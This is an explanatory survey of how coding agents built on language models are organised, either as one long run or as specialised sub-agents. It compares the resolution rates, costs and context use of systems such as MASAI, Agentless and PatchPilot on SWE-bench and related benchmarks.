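# One Long Agent Run or Several Specialised Sub-Agents: Performance, Cost and Context in LLM Coding

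## Coding agents and the ways to organise their work

A coding agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and edit code. It keeps working until it signals that the task is finished. Some developers give the whole task to a single agent, which works through it in one long run. Others divide the task among several model instances, or sub-agents, each of which does one part, such as writing a test or finding the faulty file, and returns a result. The choice affects how many tasks the system solves, what it costs to run and how much text the model must process at once.

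Programmers keep a project's files in a repository. A user who finds a fault or wants a new feature writes an issue, which describes it in ordinary language, often with an example. A developer answers with a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. Most projects also have tests, short programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. People who build benchmarks for coding agents reuse this material. They give the agent the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, hold back the tests that came with the fix, and run those hidden tests on the agent's patch.

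Much of a coding agent's job is finding the right place to edit. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 such tasks from 12 popular Python projects. The average issue has 195 words and the average repository has 438,000 lines, while the developers' own patch changes about 33 lines on average.

### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into text. The program around it, called the scaffold, gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns their output. The usual loop goes back to *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a little reasoning and then an action, the scaffold performs the action and sends back an observation, and the model reasons again.

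*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete run on a small bug in pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint can warn about comments that begin with a tag such as TODO, and its "notes" option lets users choose their own tags. A user had reported that a tag made only of punctuation, "???", produced no warning. The run used GPT-4 Turbo and went as follows.

1. The agent wrote a file with two comments, one tagged "YES" and one tagged "???", and ran pylint on it. Only "YES" produced a warning, which confirmed the bug.
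2. It searched the repository for "--notes". The search tool mistook the text for one of its own options and returned an error. A second try, with the quotation marks changed, failed in the same way.
3. It searched for "notes" and got 24 matches in eleven files, nine of them in a file named misc.py.
4. It opened misc.py, which the scaffold displays 100 lines at a time, and moved down to the code that builds the search pattern for tags. The pattern required a "word boundary" after the tag, a condition that fails when one punctuation mark follows another.
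5. It replaced that condition with one that accepts punctuation, and the scaffold displayed the edited file.
6. It ran pylint again, got both warnings, deleted its test file and submitted the patch.

The patch passed the hidden tests. It differs slightly from the developers' fix, and Yang and colleagues note that it could have side effects the tests miss.

The minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent, which many benchmarks use, adds each step to the end of one running conversation (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*). The model receives that conversation again at every call. The text it receives at one call is its context, measured in tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word), and the context window is the most it can take. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations is the trajectory. By step 6 of the pylint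 run, a scaffold that kept everything would be sending the model two useless error messages, a list of eleven files and several overlapping views of misc.py, along with the few lines that mattered.

Developers have ways to reduce this. SWE-agent shortens all but the last five observations to a single line each, some newer systems summarise the older part of a trajectory (compaction), and model vendors charge less for input that repeats an earlier call (prompt caching). Bug-fixing runs are also not always long. In runs with small or older models on 100 tasks, Raju and colleagues found that whole conversations generally stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. Failed runs tended to be longer, but the data can't show whether length contributed to failure, because a hard bug could cause both.

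### Four designs

The designs differ in who chooses the next step and in who sees which text.

| Design | Who chooses the next step | Who sees which text |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The model, after each observation | One context holds the whole trajectory |
| Fixed pipeline | A human, before the run | Each step sees what the designer passes to it |
| Orchestrator with specialised sub-agents | The orchestrator, during the run; each sub-agent within its own part | A sub-agent sees its instructions and its own work; the orchestrator sees the reports |
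| Parallel sub-agents on separate modules | The main agent divides the work; the sub-agents then choose their own steps at the same time | Each sees its own conversation and the shared files |

A single agent carried out the pylint run above. It could recover from the failed searches because nobody had told it how many searches to make.

In a fixed pipeline, the designer would set the order of steps before seeing the issue. One model call might write a reproduction test, which fails while the bug exists. Another would identify the code to change. A third would get the issue and the relevant lines of misc.py and draft several patches, and a last step would run the test on each patch and rank them. The call that drafts patches would not see the failed searches, and it could not look in another file if the location was wrong, unless the designer had provided for that. *Agentic Software Issue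 Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 studies, distinguishes pipelines from agents by what controls the next step. Mixtures are common. For example, *MASAI* (Arora, Sonwane and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sets the order of five sub-agents in advance but lets some of them choose their own actions in a loop within their step.

An orchestrator is an agent that hands out parts of the task as it works. On the pylint bug, it might start a search sub-agent with the message "find the code that builds the pattern for the notes option". The sub-agent would go through steps 2 to 4 in its own context and return two sentences naming the file and the cause. This returned text is the handoff. The error messages and file views stay in the sub-agent's context. The orchestrator can then make the edit itself, delegate it, or order another search if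 the answer looks wrong. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works much like this. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports that its main agent starts a sub-agent with a message describing the job, and that the sub-agent works on the same files, keeps its own conversation and reports back. A sub-agent may have special instructions, a restricted set of tools or a cheaper model.

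Parallel building would barely help with this bug, because the whole repair sits in one function. Lyu and colleagues argue that this is true of issue fixing in general, since a change of a few lines in one place leaves little to do in parallel. If the task were instead to write pylint from scratch, one sub-agent could write the checker for comments while others wrote the checkers for imports and variable names, and the main agent would join the parts.

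Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, trace a run in which the agent Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. The main agent wrote the common code first. After 17.5 minutes it assigned 22 commands to 20 sub-agents, which all started within 11 seconds, then waited for them all to finish. It had assumed that a sub-agent might take up to two hours. Only two sub-agents had reported back when time ran out, so the planned integration and final tests never happened. The program built, but it lacked some commands and passed 92 of 440 tests.

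### Two families of test

SWE-bench and its descendants test whether an agent can fix a software issue. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and kept those that developers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that made at least one failing test pass. An agent resolves a task if its patch makes those failing tests pass without breaking any others in the task's test set. The resolution rate is the share of tasks it resolves. Claude 2, the best model in the original trial, resolved 1.96% of tasks using files that a search program had selected.

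Several versions of SWE-bench are in use. Lite is a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks and is cheaper to run. Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as human-validated. According to Jiang and colleagues, 93 software engineers checked 1,699 of the original tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. SWE-bench-Live keeps adding recent issues so that a new model is less likely to have been trained on the answers.

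A patch can pass the tests and still not be good enough to merge. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified to review agents' patches, and the maintainers would not have merged many of the patches that passed.

In the other family of benchmarks, the agent must write a whole program. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) has 104 tasks, each of which gives the agent an empty folder and a specification from which to build a working Python library. The specifications are about 18,800 tokens long on average. The agent's code is then run against the original library's tests, which are hidden from the agent. The best agents in the first trial passed about 40% of the tests.

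*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a finished program and its documentation. The agent can run the program but cannot read its code, and must write source code that behaves the same way. It can therefore check its work against the original on any input, which NL2Repo does not allow. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, with a median of 770 hidden tests each. In May 2026, none of nine models passed every test on any task. Later studies therefore mostly compare the share of tests passed. Yang, Lieret and colleagues trust this measure only for ranking models, because a single failed test can point to a basic flaw.

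### Reading a score

SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best models. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 96.0%, a difference of one task in 500. On NL2Repo the same two models score 56.8% and 75.3%. The SWE-bench Verified tasks are also old and public. Jiang and colleagues report studies in which models named the faulty file from the issue text alone, which suggests that the project or even the fix was in their training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro may not stay useful for long either, since OpenAI later noted that the top pass rate on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

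Comparing designs is harder still, because a score depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget together. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.67% of tasks when it wrote a patch in one go from retrieved files, 11% with a plain command line and 18% in SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on Verified in the comparison above, but 83% when Li and colleagues ran it without sub-agents on 100 of the same tasks under a time limit. Chance in the choice of tasks could hardly explain the 13-point difference. Spending also varies widely. In the first ProgramBench trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 and made 475 model calls per task, while GPT 5.4 cost $0.33 and made 16.

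SWE-bench's site partly addresses this by showing every model in the same mini-SWE-agent scaffold in its default view of Verified. This helps readers choose a model, but choosing between one agent and several requires testing the same model in both designs and recording what each run cost. Published scores seldom come from such comparisons. Jiang and colleagues found that free-running agents, rather than pipelines, had the highest reported resolution rates, but those agents also used the newest and strongest models, so they declined to attribute the results to the design.

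### The claims on each side

Arora and colleagues give several reasons for dividing a bug fix among sub-agents. A long trajectory costs more and fills the context with material that can distract the model, whereas a sub-agent starts with a nearly empty context and reads only what its own part requires. Sub-agents can also specialise, so the one that writes tests can have different instructions and methods from the one that ranks patches. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation*, a review of 114 academic and industry sources, Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues (2026) describe similar hopes for giving agents defined roles and spreading the load among them, but they also list high computing cost as one of the obstacles to using such systems.

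The drawback of using sub-agents is the handoff, because the receiving agent has only what the sender wrote down unless it goes back to the files. In pylint, the faulty condition occurs on two lines, one for ordinary tags and one for users who have also set a custom pattern. If a search sub-agent reported only the first line, the next sub-agent, working from that report, would make only half the repair. The single agent had both lines in its context when it made its edit.

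The safe course for the receiving agent is to read misc.py again, which means paying for the same reading twice. Parallel sub-agents can multiply this repetition, because each may need to learn the same project before writing its part. So the saving is uncertain even in principle. A single agent keeps resending its own history, while several sub-agents read the same files, and which costs more depends on the task and on how much the handoffs leave out.

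## MASAI: a bug fix divided among five sub-agents

MASAI (Modular Architecture for Software-engineering AI), which a group at Microsoft Research India released in June 2024, is the clearest early attempt to gain the expected benefits of dividing the work among agents. Arora and colleagues reasoned that no single strategy suits every part of a hard bug, and that human engineers split such a problem into parts and handle them differently. They therefore gave the parts to five sub-agents that work in a fixed order, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

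### What each sub-agent does

Arora and colleagues define a sub-agent by its input, strategy and output. The input consists of the repository, any results needed from other sub-agents, the permitted actions and instructions. The strategy is how the sub-agent uses the model. It may be a ReAct loop, or a single answer in which the model writes out its reasoning first (chain of thought). The output is a specification of what the sub-agent must return and in what format. Sub-agents share information only when one's output is passed into another's input.

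| Sub-agent | What it receives | What it may do | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test Template Generator | The repository, without the issue | Read code, list folders, run commands, write files | A sample test that runs, and the command to run it |
| Issue Reproducer | The repository, the issue, the sample test and its command | The same | A reproduction test and its command |
| Edit Localizer | The repository and the issue | Read code, list folders, run commands, mark places to change | A list of files, classes and functions to edit |
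| Fixer | The issue and the code at the marked places | Only answer | Several candidate patches |
| Ranker | The issue, the patches, the reproduction test and its command | Only answer | The patches in order of likely success |

MASAI has a Test Template Generator because projects test their code in very different ways. Django, a framework for building websites, has its own testing system, and a new test must extend a particular class to run. On one Django issue, the agent OpenDevin tried to install a different testing tool and used up its budget. MASAI's sub-agent read the project's documentation and existing tests, then wrote a sample test with the right class, which the Issue Reproducer only had to adapt to the bug.

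The first three sub-agents work in ReAct loops of at most 25 steps each. If the sample test doesn't run cleanly, the Test Template Generator can try again up to three times, with a little more randomness in the model's output each time. If the Edit Localizer reaches the end of its loop without marking anything, it must choose from the places it has already read.

Some of the saving in context comes from the file-reading tool, which a single agent could also use. When a sub-agent asks to read a whole file, the scaffold returns only the names and parameters of the functions and classes in it. The sub-agent must ask for a particular function to see the full code.

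The Fixer has no tools. It receives the issue and the marked code, and writes five patches. For each change, it copies the old lines and then writes the new ones. The scaffold searches the file for the old lines, uses the closest match if the model has copied them slightly wrong, and rejects any edit with invalid syntax.

The scaffold then runs the reproduction test on each patch, and the Ranker uses the results to judge whether the patch changed the test's outcome. A change from fail to pass or from pass to fail counts, since the Issue Reproducer may have written a test that passes while the bug exists. The Ranker then ranks the patches, and MASAI submits the top one after adding any missing import statements and discarding any edits to the project's existing tests. If there is no reproduction test, the Ranker ranks the patches using only the issue.

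### One issue from report to patch

Arora and colleagues illustrate the system with issue 13142 from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The user who filed the issue had found that two functions of GaussianMixture, a class for grouping data into clusters, behaved inconsistently, and included an example.

1. The Test Template Generator wrote a sample test for scikit-learn, unrelated to the bug, and returned it with the command that runs it.
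2. The Issue Reproducer used the sample to write a test that showed the inconsistency.
3. The Edit Localizer found the class that the user had named. From there it followed the names used in the code, and the links to the more general classes on which GaussianMixture builds, until it reached the cause.
4. The Fixer received the code that the Edit Localizer had marked and drafted a set of patches.
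5. The Ranker got the test results. One patch passed and the others failed, so it put that patch first and MASAI submitted it.

The third step was the hard one. Four rival systems that Arora and colleagues examined (SWE-agent, OpenDevin, Aider and CodeR) failed to find the faulty function in this case.

The example also shows how little passes between the sub-agents. The Edit Localizer doesn't receive the reproduction test, so it has to reproduce the bug again if running it would help the search. If the Edit Localizer had stopped at the class named in the issue, neither the Fixer nor the Ranker could have looked further or sent the work back.

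### Results on 300 issues

MASAI resolved 28.33% of SWE-bench Lite, or 85 of its 300 issues, at an average cost of $1.96 per issue. Its score tied with CodeR's for the highest among the systems Arora and colleagues compared. *UTBoost* (2025) reports slightly lower scores for MASAI, 27.33% on the official leaderboard and 26.67% after stricter tests exposed some faulty patches. The stricter tests hardly change MASAI's lead over SWE-agent on GPT-4o, which also drops, from 18.33% to 17.00%.

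Much of the evidence for a separate Edit Localizer is how often MASAI found the right files. Its patches covered every file in the developers' own fix in 75% of cases, against 61% for SWE-agent. Arora and colleagues credit the ReAct loop, the sub-agent's narrow objective and the design of its tools, and they attribute the first two to the modular design. But SWE-agent also works in a ReAct loop, so the loop can't explain the difference. In another of their examples, the Edit Localizer asked for a function that didn't exist in the file it named, and the read tool corrected the search by offering a close match in a different file. That benefit came from the tool, and SWE-agent also located the fault in that issue.

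Finding the right files does not guarantee a fix. Starship, a commercial system, found them in about 91% of cases but resolved only 23.67% of the issues.

The models differed too. SWE-agent's score came from GPT-4 Turbo, and Aider alternated between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Arora and colleagues list this among their limitations. Still, MASAI's newer model doesn't seem to explain its lead over SWE-agent. *Agentless* (2024), which describes a rival pipeline, reports that SWE-agent on GPT-4o resolved 18.33% of the issues and covered the right files in 58.3%, almost the same as with GPT-4 Turbo.

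Arora and colleagues' results include one single agent on GPT-4o, OpenDevin. It resolved 16.00% of issues in runs that did not receive the developers' discussion of the issue as a hint, as some of its other runs did. *OpenHands* (2024) reports 22.0% on GPT-4o for a later version of the same agent, renamed OpenHands. MASAI therefore led these single agents by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points on the same model, but the systems also differ in their tools, their instructions and the number of patches they try.

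To compare repair separately from search, Arora and colleagues counted only the issues where both MASAI and the rival system had found the right files. MASAI resolved 67 of the 164 issues it shared with OpenDevin without hints, while OpenDevin resolved 39. MASAI and Aider each resolved 71 of the issues they shared. Aider doesn't use specialised sub-agents, but it starts again from scratch when its patch fails basic checks, so it also gets more than one attempt.

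### Choosing among five patches

The paper's most informative experiment concerns the last step. Arora and colleagues varied how many patches the Fixer wrote and how the system chose among them, while leaving the rest of MASAI unchanged.

| Patches | How the system chooses | Resolved | Issues out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No choice | 23.33% | 70 |
| 5 | At random | 22.28% | about 67 |
| 5 | The model ranks them without a test | 23.33% | 70 |
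| 5 | The model ranks them with the reproduction test | 28.33% | 85 |
| 5 | A perfect judge | 35.00% | 105 |

A perfect judge picks a correct patch whenever the five include one. It is hypothetical, since it needs the hidden tests, but it shows the most issues that any selection method could resolve. Going from one patch to five raised that maximum from 70 issues to 105.

Sampling more patches doesn't help by itself. Picking one of five at random is equivalent to drawing a single patch, so the first two rows of the table estimate nearly the same thing, and the gap of about three issues between them gives a rough idea of the noise. GPT-4o did no better when it ranked the patches by reading them, but it gained 15 issues when given the test results. The reproduction test therefore recovered 15 of the 35 extra issues that sampling had made possible. The other 20 were lost because the Ranker chose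 a wrong patch when a right one was available.

On a second Django issue, MASAI, CodeR, Aider and OpenDevin all found the right place to edit, but only MASAI fixed the bug. Only one of its five patches was correct, and the Ranker used test results to pick it. Aider submitted a patch that passed the project's existing tests but was still wrong.

The gain is limited partly because a model's test can be wrong. Arora and colleagues give examples of successful reproduction tests but no overall success rate. Agentless, which also selects patches this way, produced tests that appeared to reproduce the bug for 213 of the same 300 issues, but only 94 of those tests showed the issue as resolved once the developers' fix was in place. The other 119 could lead the system to reject a correct patch.

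Tests can also accept a bad patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an experiment on 449 tasks. Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed model-written tests, 50 failed the withheld tests, as did 58 of 176 from GPT-4o. Even a perfect reproduction test checks only that the reported bug is gone, and some patches in the same experiment passed the benchmark's own reproduction tests but broke something else. MASAI's Ranker, as Arora and colleagues describe it, doesn't run the project's existing tests, which might catch such breakage.

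### Whether this requires separate agents

The table is good evidence for sampling several patches and choosing one with a test, but much weaker evidence for dividing the work among agents, because every row describes the same system of five sub-agents, with no single agent for comparison.

A single agent can write a reproduction test, as the one in the pylint run did before it changed the code. A developer can also run a single agent five times, keep the five patches and use a test to choose among them. Arora and colleagues contrast their method with agents that keep refining one patch, but they don't try choosing among patches from repeated single-agent runs.

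*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) has since tested something close to it. SWE-agent ran 16 times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so every candidate patch came from a complete single-agent run. With the open model Qwen3-32B, a patch picked at random resolved the task 22.6% of the time. Choosing with generated tests raised this to 33.6%, while perfect selection would have reached 51.4%. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder, the three figures were 39.6%, 49.0% and 65.6%. So choosing patches with generated tests works when a single agent does the whole repair.

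A separate agent wrote the tests. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model than either of the two that wrote the patches, so part of the gain may come from the better model. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with one agent trained to write reproduction tests and another that does the whole repair. In that system, extra runs of the testing agent could be a better use of computing power than extra runs of the editing agent alone. Both systems use separate agents for repair and checking, but neither needs MASAI's further division of the repair into search and patch writing.

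The reproduction test may no longer be the best way to choose a patch. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 judged the Qwen3-32B patches from the issue and the patch alone and reached 37.1%, which beat the tests. The best method, at 40.6%, had an agent explore the repository and write a checklist, which GPT-5 then used to mark each patch. MASAI's finding that a model can't choose well without a test therefore seems specific to GPT-4o, or at least to the way MASAI used it.

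Separate contexts might still make it less likely that one misreading of the issue affects both the reproduction test and the patch. An agent that writes both in one trajectory could build the same mistake into each. MASAI's Fixer never sees the test, so it can't tailor a patch to it. Arora and colleagues didn't measure this possible benefit, and it would be limited because both sub-agents start from the same issue text and use the same model.

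Tests also serve a different purpose in a single run, where there is only one patch in progress and a failed test leads to more revision rather than the choice of another patch. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied such tests by changing the instructions given to single agents on SWE-bench Verified. They asked two models to write new test files and told two others not to. GPT-5.2, which had rarely written any, wrote them on 93% of the tasks when asked and resolved as many tasks as before, 359 of 500. Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 13 fewer tasks when told not to write tests, but used 49% fewer input tokens.

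None of the four changes in the share of tasks resolved was statistically significant, though the data for Kimi K2 Thinking are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run existing tests and make quick checks without creating a file. These results are consistent with MASAI's, because none of these agents used its tests to choose between finished patches. They suggest that adding a test-writing step isn't worthwhile for some models unless the system has several patches to compare.

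### Whether shorter trajectories saved money

Arora and colleagues expected shorter trajectories to lower the cost, but the only cost per issue they report is MASAI's average of $1.96. They don't break it down by sub-agent, and they give no cost for a single agent on GPT-4o.

Costs from other models can't fill the gap, because the price per token varies between models. *Agentless* reports that SWE-agent used about 245,000 tokens per issue on GPT-4 and about 498,000 on GPT-4o, yet the cost barely changed, from $2.51 to $2.53, because GPT-4o was half the price per token. Even figures for the same agent and model may not be comparable. OpenHands quotes $1.67 for SWE-agent on GPT-4 Turbo, but Yang and colleagues averaged their costs only over the issues that the agent resolved. If failed runs cost more, that average understates the cost per attempted issue.

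Same-model costs do exist outside the paper. The last column below divides the average cost by the share of issues resolved.

| System on GPT-4o | Resolved | Cost per issue | Cost per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, one loop | 22.0% | $1.72 | $7.82 |
| SWE-agent, one loop | 18.33% | $2.53 | $13.80 |
| MASAI, five sub-agents | 28.33% | $1.96 | $6.92 |
| Moatless, one loop for search and one for repair | 24.67% | $0.14 | $0.57 |

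MASAI cost 14% more per issue than one single agent and 23% less than the other, so whether dividing the work saves money depends on which single agent is used for comparison. Per resolved issue, MASAI was the cheapest of the three, though only slightly cheaper than OpenHands. Moatless also divides the work, and its resolution rate came within four percentage points of MASAI's for about a fourteenth of the price. Differences in what each loop reads and how much checking the system does can evidently matter more than the number of parts.

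The comparison is also a little unfair to MASAI, whose $1.96 covers writing a test, drafting five patches and ranking them. The short trajectories may have saved money, with the extra patches and tests offsetting the savings. To find out, researchers would have to run a single agent on the same model with the same tools, let it produce five patches and choose among them with the same kind of test, and then measure the total cost. Arora and colleagues didn't do this, but later researchers did test hand-designed sub-agents with the model held fixed.

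### Scores since 2024

MASAI did not lead for long. The June version of the abstract described its 28.33% as the highest, but the version on the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, describes it as "competitive". Single agents on newer models have since resolved far more issues. GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent resolved 168 of the same 300 issues, or 56.0%, according to *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026).

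The gap is even larger on SWE-bench Verified. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), a study of the systems on the benchmark's public rankings, reports a score of 32.6% for MASAI. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent, with a command line as its only tool and an average cost of $1.29 per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 96.4% for $0.10 per task. The Claude runs averaged 1.09 million tokens per task, more than twice what SWE-agent had used with GPT-4o. A strong model can therefore fix nearly all of these bugs in one long run, but nobody has published a MASAI score with these models, so we can't tell what five sub-agents would add today.

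## Other divisions of a bug fix, as their builders report them

MASAI's five sub-agents are only one way to divide a bug fix. Other developers have used three steps, added a planning step before the repair, let a failed test restart the search, or put a manager agent in charge of a small team of agents. Nearly all the figures for these designs come from their builders' own papers. These papers describe in detail what each step passes to the next, and some report how much worse the system performs without a given step, but they are weaker evidence on whether a divided system beats a single agent.

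### Pipelines that run one way

In Agentless, the 2024 pipeline with the unreliable reproduction tests described above, a program asks the model a fixed series of questions, and the model never chooses an action.

1. To find the fault, the model reads the issue and a tree of the project's file names, and lists the files it suspects. A text search adds candidates. For the top three files, the model sees an outline of the classes and functions, picks the relevant ones, reads their code and marks the places to edit. It marks places four times, giving four sets.
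2. To repair the fault, the model receives the issue and the code around the marked places. It writes ten patches for each set, or 40 in all.
3. To choose a patch, the program has the model write 40 reproduction tests and keeps the most common of those that show the bug. It runs the project's existing tests on every patch, keeps the patches with the fewest failures, applies the reproduction test and submits the patch that occurs most often among the survivors.

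*Agentless* reports that this procedure, with GPT-4o, resolved 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (32.0%) at $0.70 each. MASAI had resolved 28.33% at $1.96. Each question contains only the text that the program selects, so no long history builds up. Agentless used about 78,000 tokens per issue, less than a sixth of what SWE-agent used on the same model.

Agentless's higher score may come from choosing from 40 patches instead of five, and from running the project's existing tests, which MASAI's Ranker doesn't do. Better fault localisation doesn't explain it, because Agentless's patches covered the right files in 69.7% of cases, compared with 75% for MASAI.

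*CodeR* (2024), whose system tied with MASAI, describes a more flexible arrangement in which a human writes several plans in advance. Each plan specifies which agent starts and which takes over depending on the result. One plan follows the standard steps, while another is for fixing simple issues directly. Each agent passes the next a summary of all its actions. CodeR used about 324,000 tokens per issue and cost $3.34, nearly five times as much as Agentless. In *AgentForge* (2026), by contrast, each of five agents passes on a single product: a plan, a set of code changes, tests, repairs or a review.

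### Sending a failed patch back

If all 40 of its patches are wrong, Agentless can't use the test results to write a better one. *PatchPilot* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) kept the order of steps set by humans but added a way to return to a patch and revise it using the test results.

PatchPilot writes its reproduction test first. The localisation step receives the test, its output and a list of the files that ran during it, whereas MASAI's Edit Localizer never receives the test. A further step adds related code that the patch writer may need. The model drafts a plan for each patch before writing it, and PatchPilot prompts it for the smallest possible change in some cases and a more thorough one in others. If no patch passes every test, PatchPilot returns the best one to the patch-writing step with its test results. If no patch in a batch passes any additional tests, localisation starts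 again with those results.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PatchPilot resolved 45.33% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.97 per issue and 53.6% of SWE-bench Verified at $0.99. Li and colleagues added its parts in stages on Lite to measure how much each part contributed.

| Version of PatchPilot | Issues resolved out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Simple search and patch writing, with a majority vote among patches | 98 |
| PatchPilot's own search and patch writing, with a majority vote | 116 |
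| The same, choosing with the reproduction test | 111 |
| The same, choosing with the reproduction test and existing tests | 125 |
| Full system, which also refines failed patches | 136 |

Refinement resolved 11 more issues. Li and colleagues conclude that improving a partly correct patch works better than starting again, but they don't report the cost of each version, so extra model calls could account for some of the gain.

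Choosing patches by the reproduction test alone resolved five fewer issues than choosing by majority vote, although MASAI resolved 15 more issues by using its test. Li and colleagues suggest that some patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else, which the existing tests caught. The difference of five issues could also be due to chance.

They also argue that an order set by humans gives more repeatable results. To test this, they ran PatchPilot and OpenHands three times each on GPT-4o, using 45 issues that both systems had resolved before. PatchPilot resolved 30, 32 and 35 of them, and OpenHands resolved 15, 20 and 21. The two sets of results are about equally spread out, and three runs are too few to show a difference in stability. PatchPilot resolved more issues for less than half the money, averaging $12.65 per run compared with $33.69 for OpenHands.

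### More diagnosis before the repair

A list of places to edit doesn't show the patch writer what to change, so *SGAGENT* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts a "suggester" between the localiser and the fixer. The localiser passes on up to five places and a summary of what it has learned. The suggester, which is instructed to treat those places as correct, reads the surrounding code and writes a suggested repair for each one. The fixer turns these suggestions into patches. It may check exact lines, but it doesn't look for other places or other ways to repair the bug.

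An issue in Requests, a Python library for sending web requests, illustrates the suggester's intended benefit. Programmers can give the library "hooks", functions that it calls at set moments. A user reported that passing a list of hooks when creating a request caused a failure, and proposed changing the code that creates requests. Without the suggester, SGAgent followed that proposal and its patch failed the tests. The suggester recommended changing the method that this code calls to register hooks. The resulting patch passed because it also covered hooks registered later.

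On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SGAgent resolved 154 of the 300 Lite issues (51.3%) at $1.48 each. Without the suggester it resolved 114, although it found the right files almost as accurately. A version for security flaws, running on GPT-4o, fixed 24 of 50 with the suggester and 13 without it. These results suggest that the extra reading and planning improved the repair.

The suggester was also the most expensive of the three agents, at $0.59 per issue. If the other two cost the same without it, each additional issue resolved cost about $4.40. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the fixer could do the same reading itself, or whether the money would have been better spent on more patches. They acknowledge that a single agent could go through the same three phases. They preferred separate agents to keep each context short and to stop the model from writing a patch too early, but they didn't compare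 this design with a single agent.

Much of SGAgent's score depends on the number of patches it tries. It searches for the fault four times and writes ten patches for each place it finds. With only the model's most predictable patch, SGAgent's three roles resolved 113 issues, fewer than the 125 that OpenHands, a single agent, resolved with the same model. OpenHands had an advantage in this comparison because it can run tests as it works. A majority vote among SGAgent's patches raised its total to 121, existing tests raised it to 134, and a reproduction test raised it to 154.

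*AgenticRepair* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) repairs security flaws in C and C++ programs, where the code that crashes may be far from the cause. It divides the diagnosis among three sub-agents that work in parallel. One traces how data moves through the code, another examines the program as it crashes, and the third searches the project's history for the change that introduced the flaw. Each writes a short summary with a likely cause and suggested repairs. A repair sub-agent receives all three, then edits the code, rebuilds the program and reruns the crashing input until the error disappears.

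With GPT-5.2, AgenticRepair fixed 220 of the 300 flaws in SEC-bench (73.3%), while a general-purpose agent built with the Smolagents library fixed 134 with the same model. Fu and colleagues don't report costs.

Fu and colleagues tested reduced versions on 200 of the flaws, of which the full system fixed 150. Removing any one of the three diagnosing sub-agents lost only one to four fixes. They take this as a sign that the three complement one another, but it could equally mean that the three duplicate much of the work, since each starts by identifying the relevant files. They didn't test a version with all three removed.

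They did test a version that gave the whole job to one agent. It fixed 61 of the 200 flaws under strict scoring, which requires the program to finish without signalling any error. When they accepted the exit status that the benchmark expects, it fixed 110 and the full system fixed 160. This change in scoring narrows the gap from 44.5 percentage points to 25.

Fu and colleagues think that a single agent struggles to use so much material from different sources. But under strict scoring the merged agent also did worse than the ordinary Smolagents agent, which fixed 90 of the same 200 flaws without the special diagnosis. Either too much material or a poor set-up of the merged version could explain that. Most of the work in the full system also happens in one run. The repair sub-agent averaged 28 steps, and each of the others averaged seven to nine.

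### Trying several places

Rerunning a model doesn't always produce a new idea. In *PhoenixRepair*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a Django issue on which an agent edited the same wrong file in five separate runs, but wrote a correct patch when told where to edit. Their system makes the model consider other places to edit and then learn from its attempts. An issue in pylint, which was checking folders it should have ignored, illustrates the procedure.

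1. A search agent looked for the fault five times. It saw its earlier answers each time, so that it would look elsewhere. After the system removed duplicates, two places remained.
2. A coding agent wrote and tested a patch at each place.
3. A selection agent compared the patches by the quality of the agent's own tests and the share of existing tests that passed. It kept the more promising place.
4. An analysis agent read the attempt at that place. It found that the patch skipped ignored subfolders but could still check an ignored folder at the top level.
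5. The coding agent received this advice and wrote a new patch, which resolved the issue.

While more than one place remains, the system repeats repair, selection and analysis. If the search finds more than four places, another agent follows links between files and adds at most two more.

Jiang and colleagues built PhoenixRepair on top of SWE-agent and compared the two on five models, which makes this one of the better controlled builders' reports. PhoenixRepair resolved more issues with every model, leading by 3.8 to 5.0 percentage points on Verified. With DeepSeek-V3.2 it resolved 372 of 500 issues, 25 more than SWE-agent. It resolved 11 fewer when it considered only one place, and 15 fewer without the repeated analysis. The additional search agent added only one fix.

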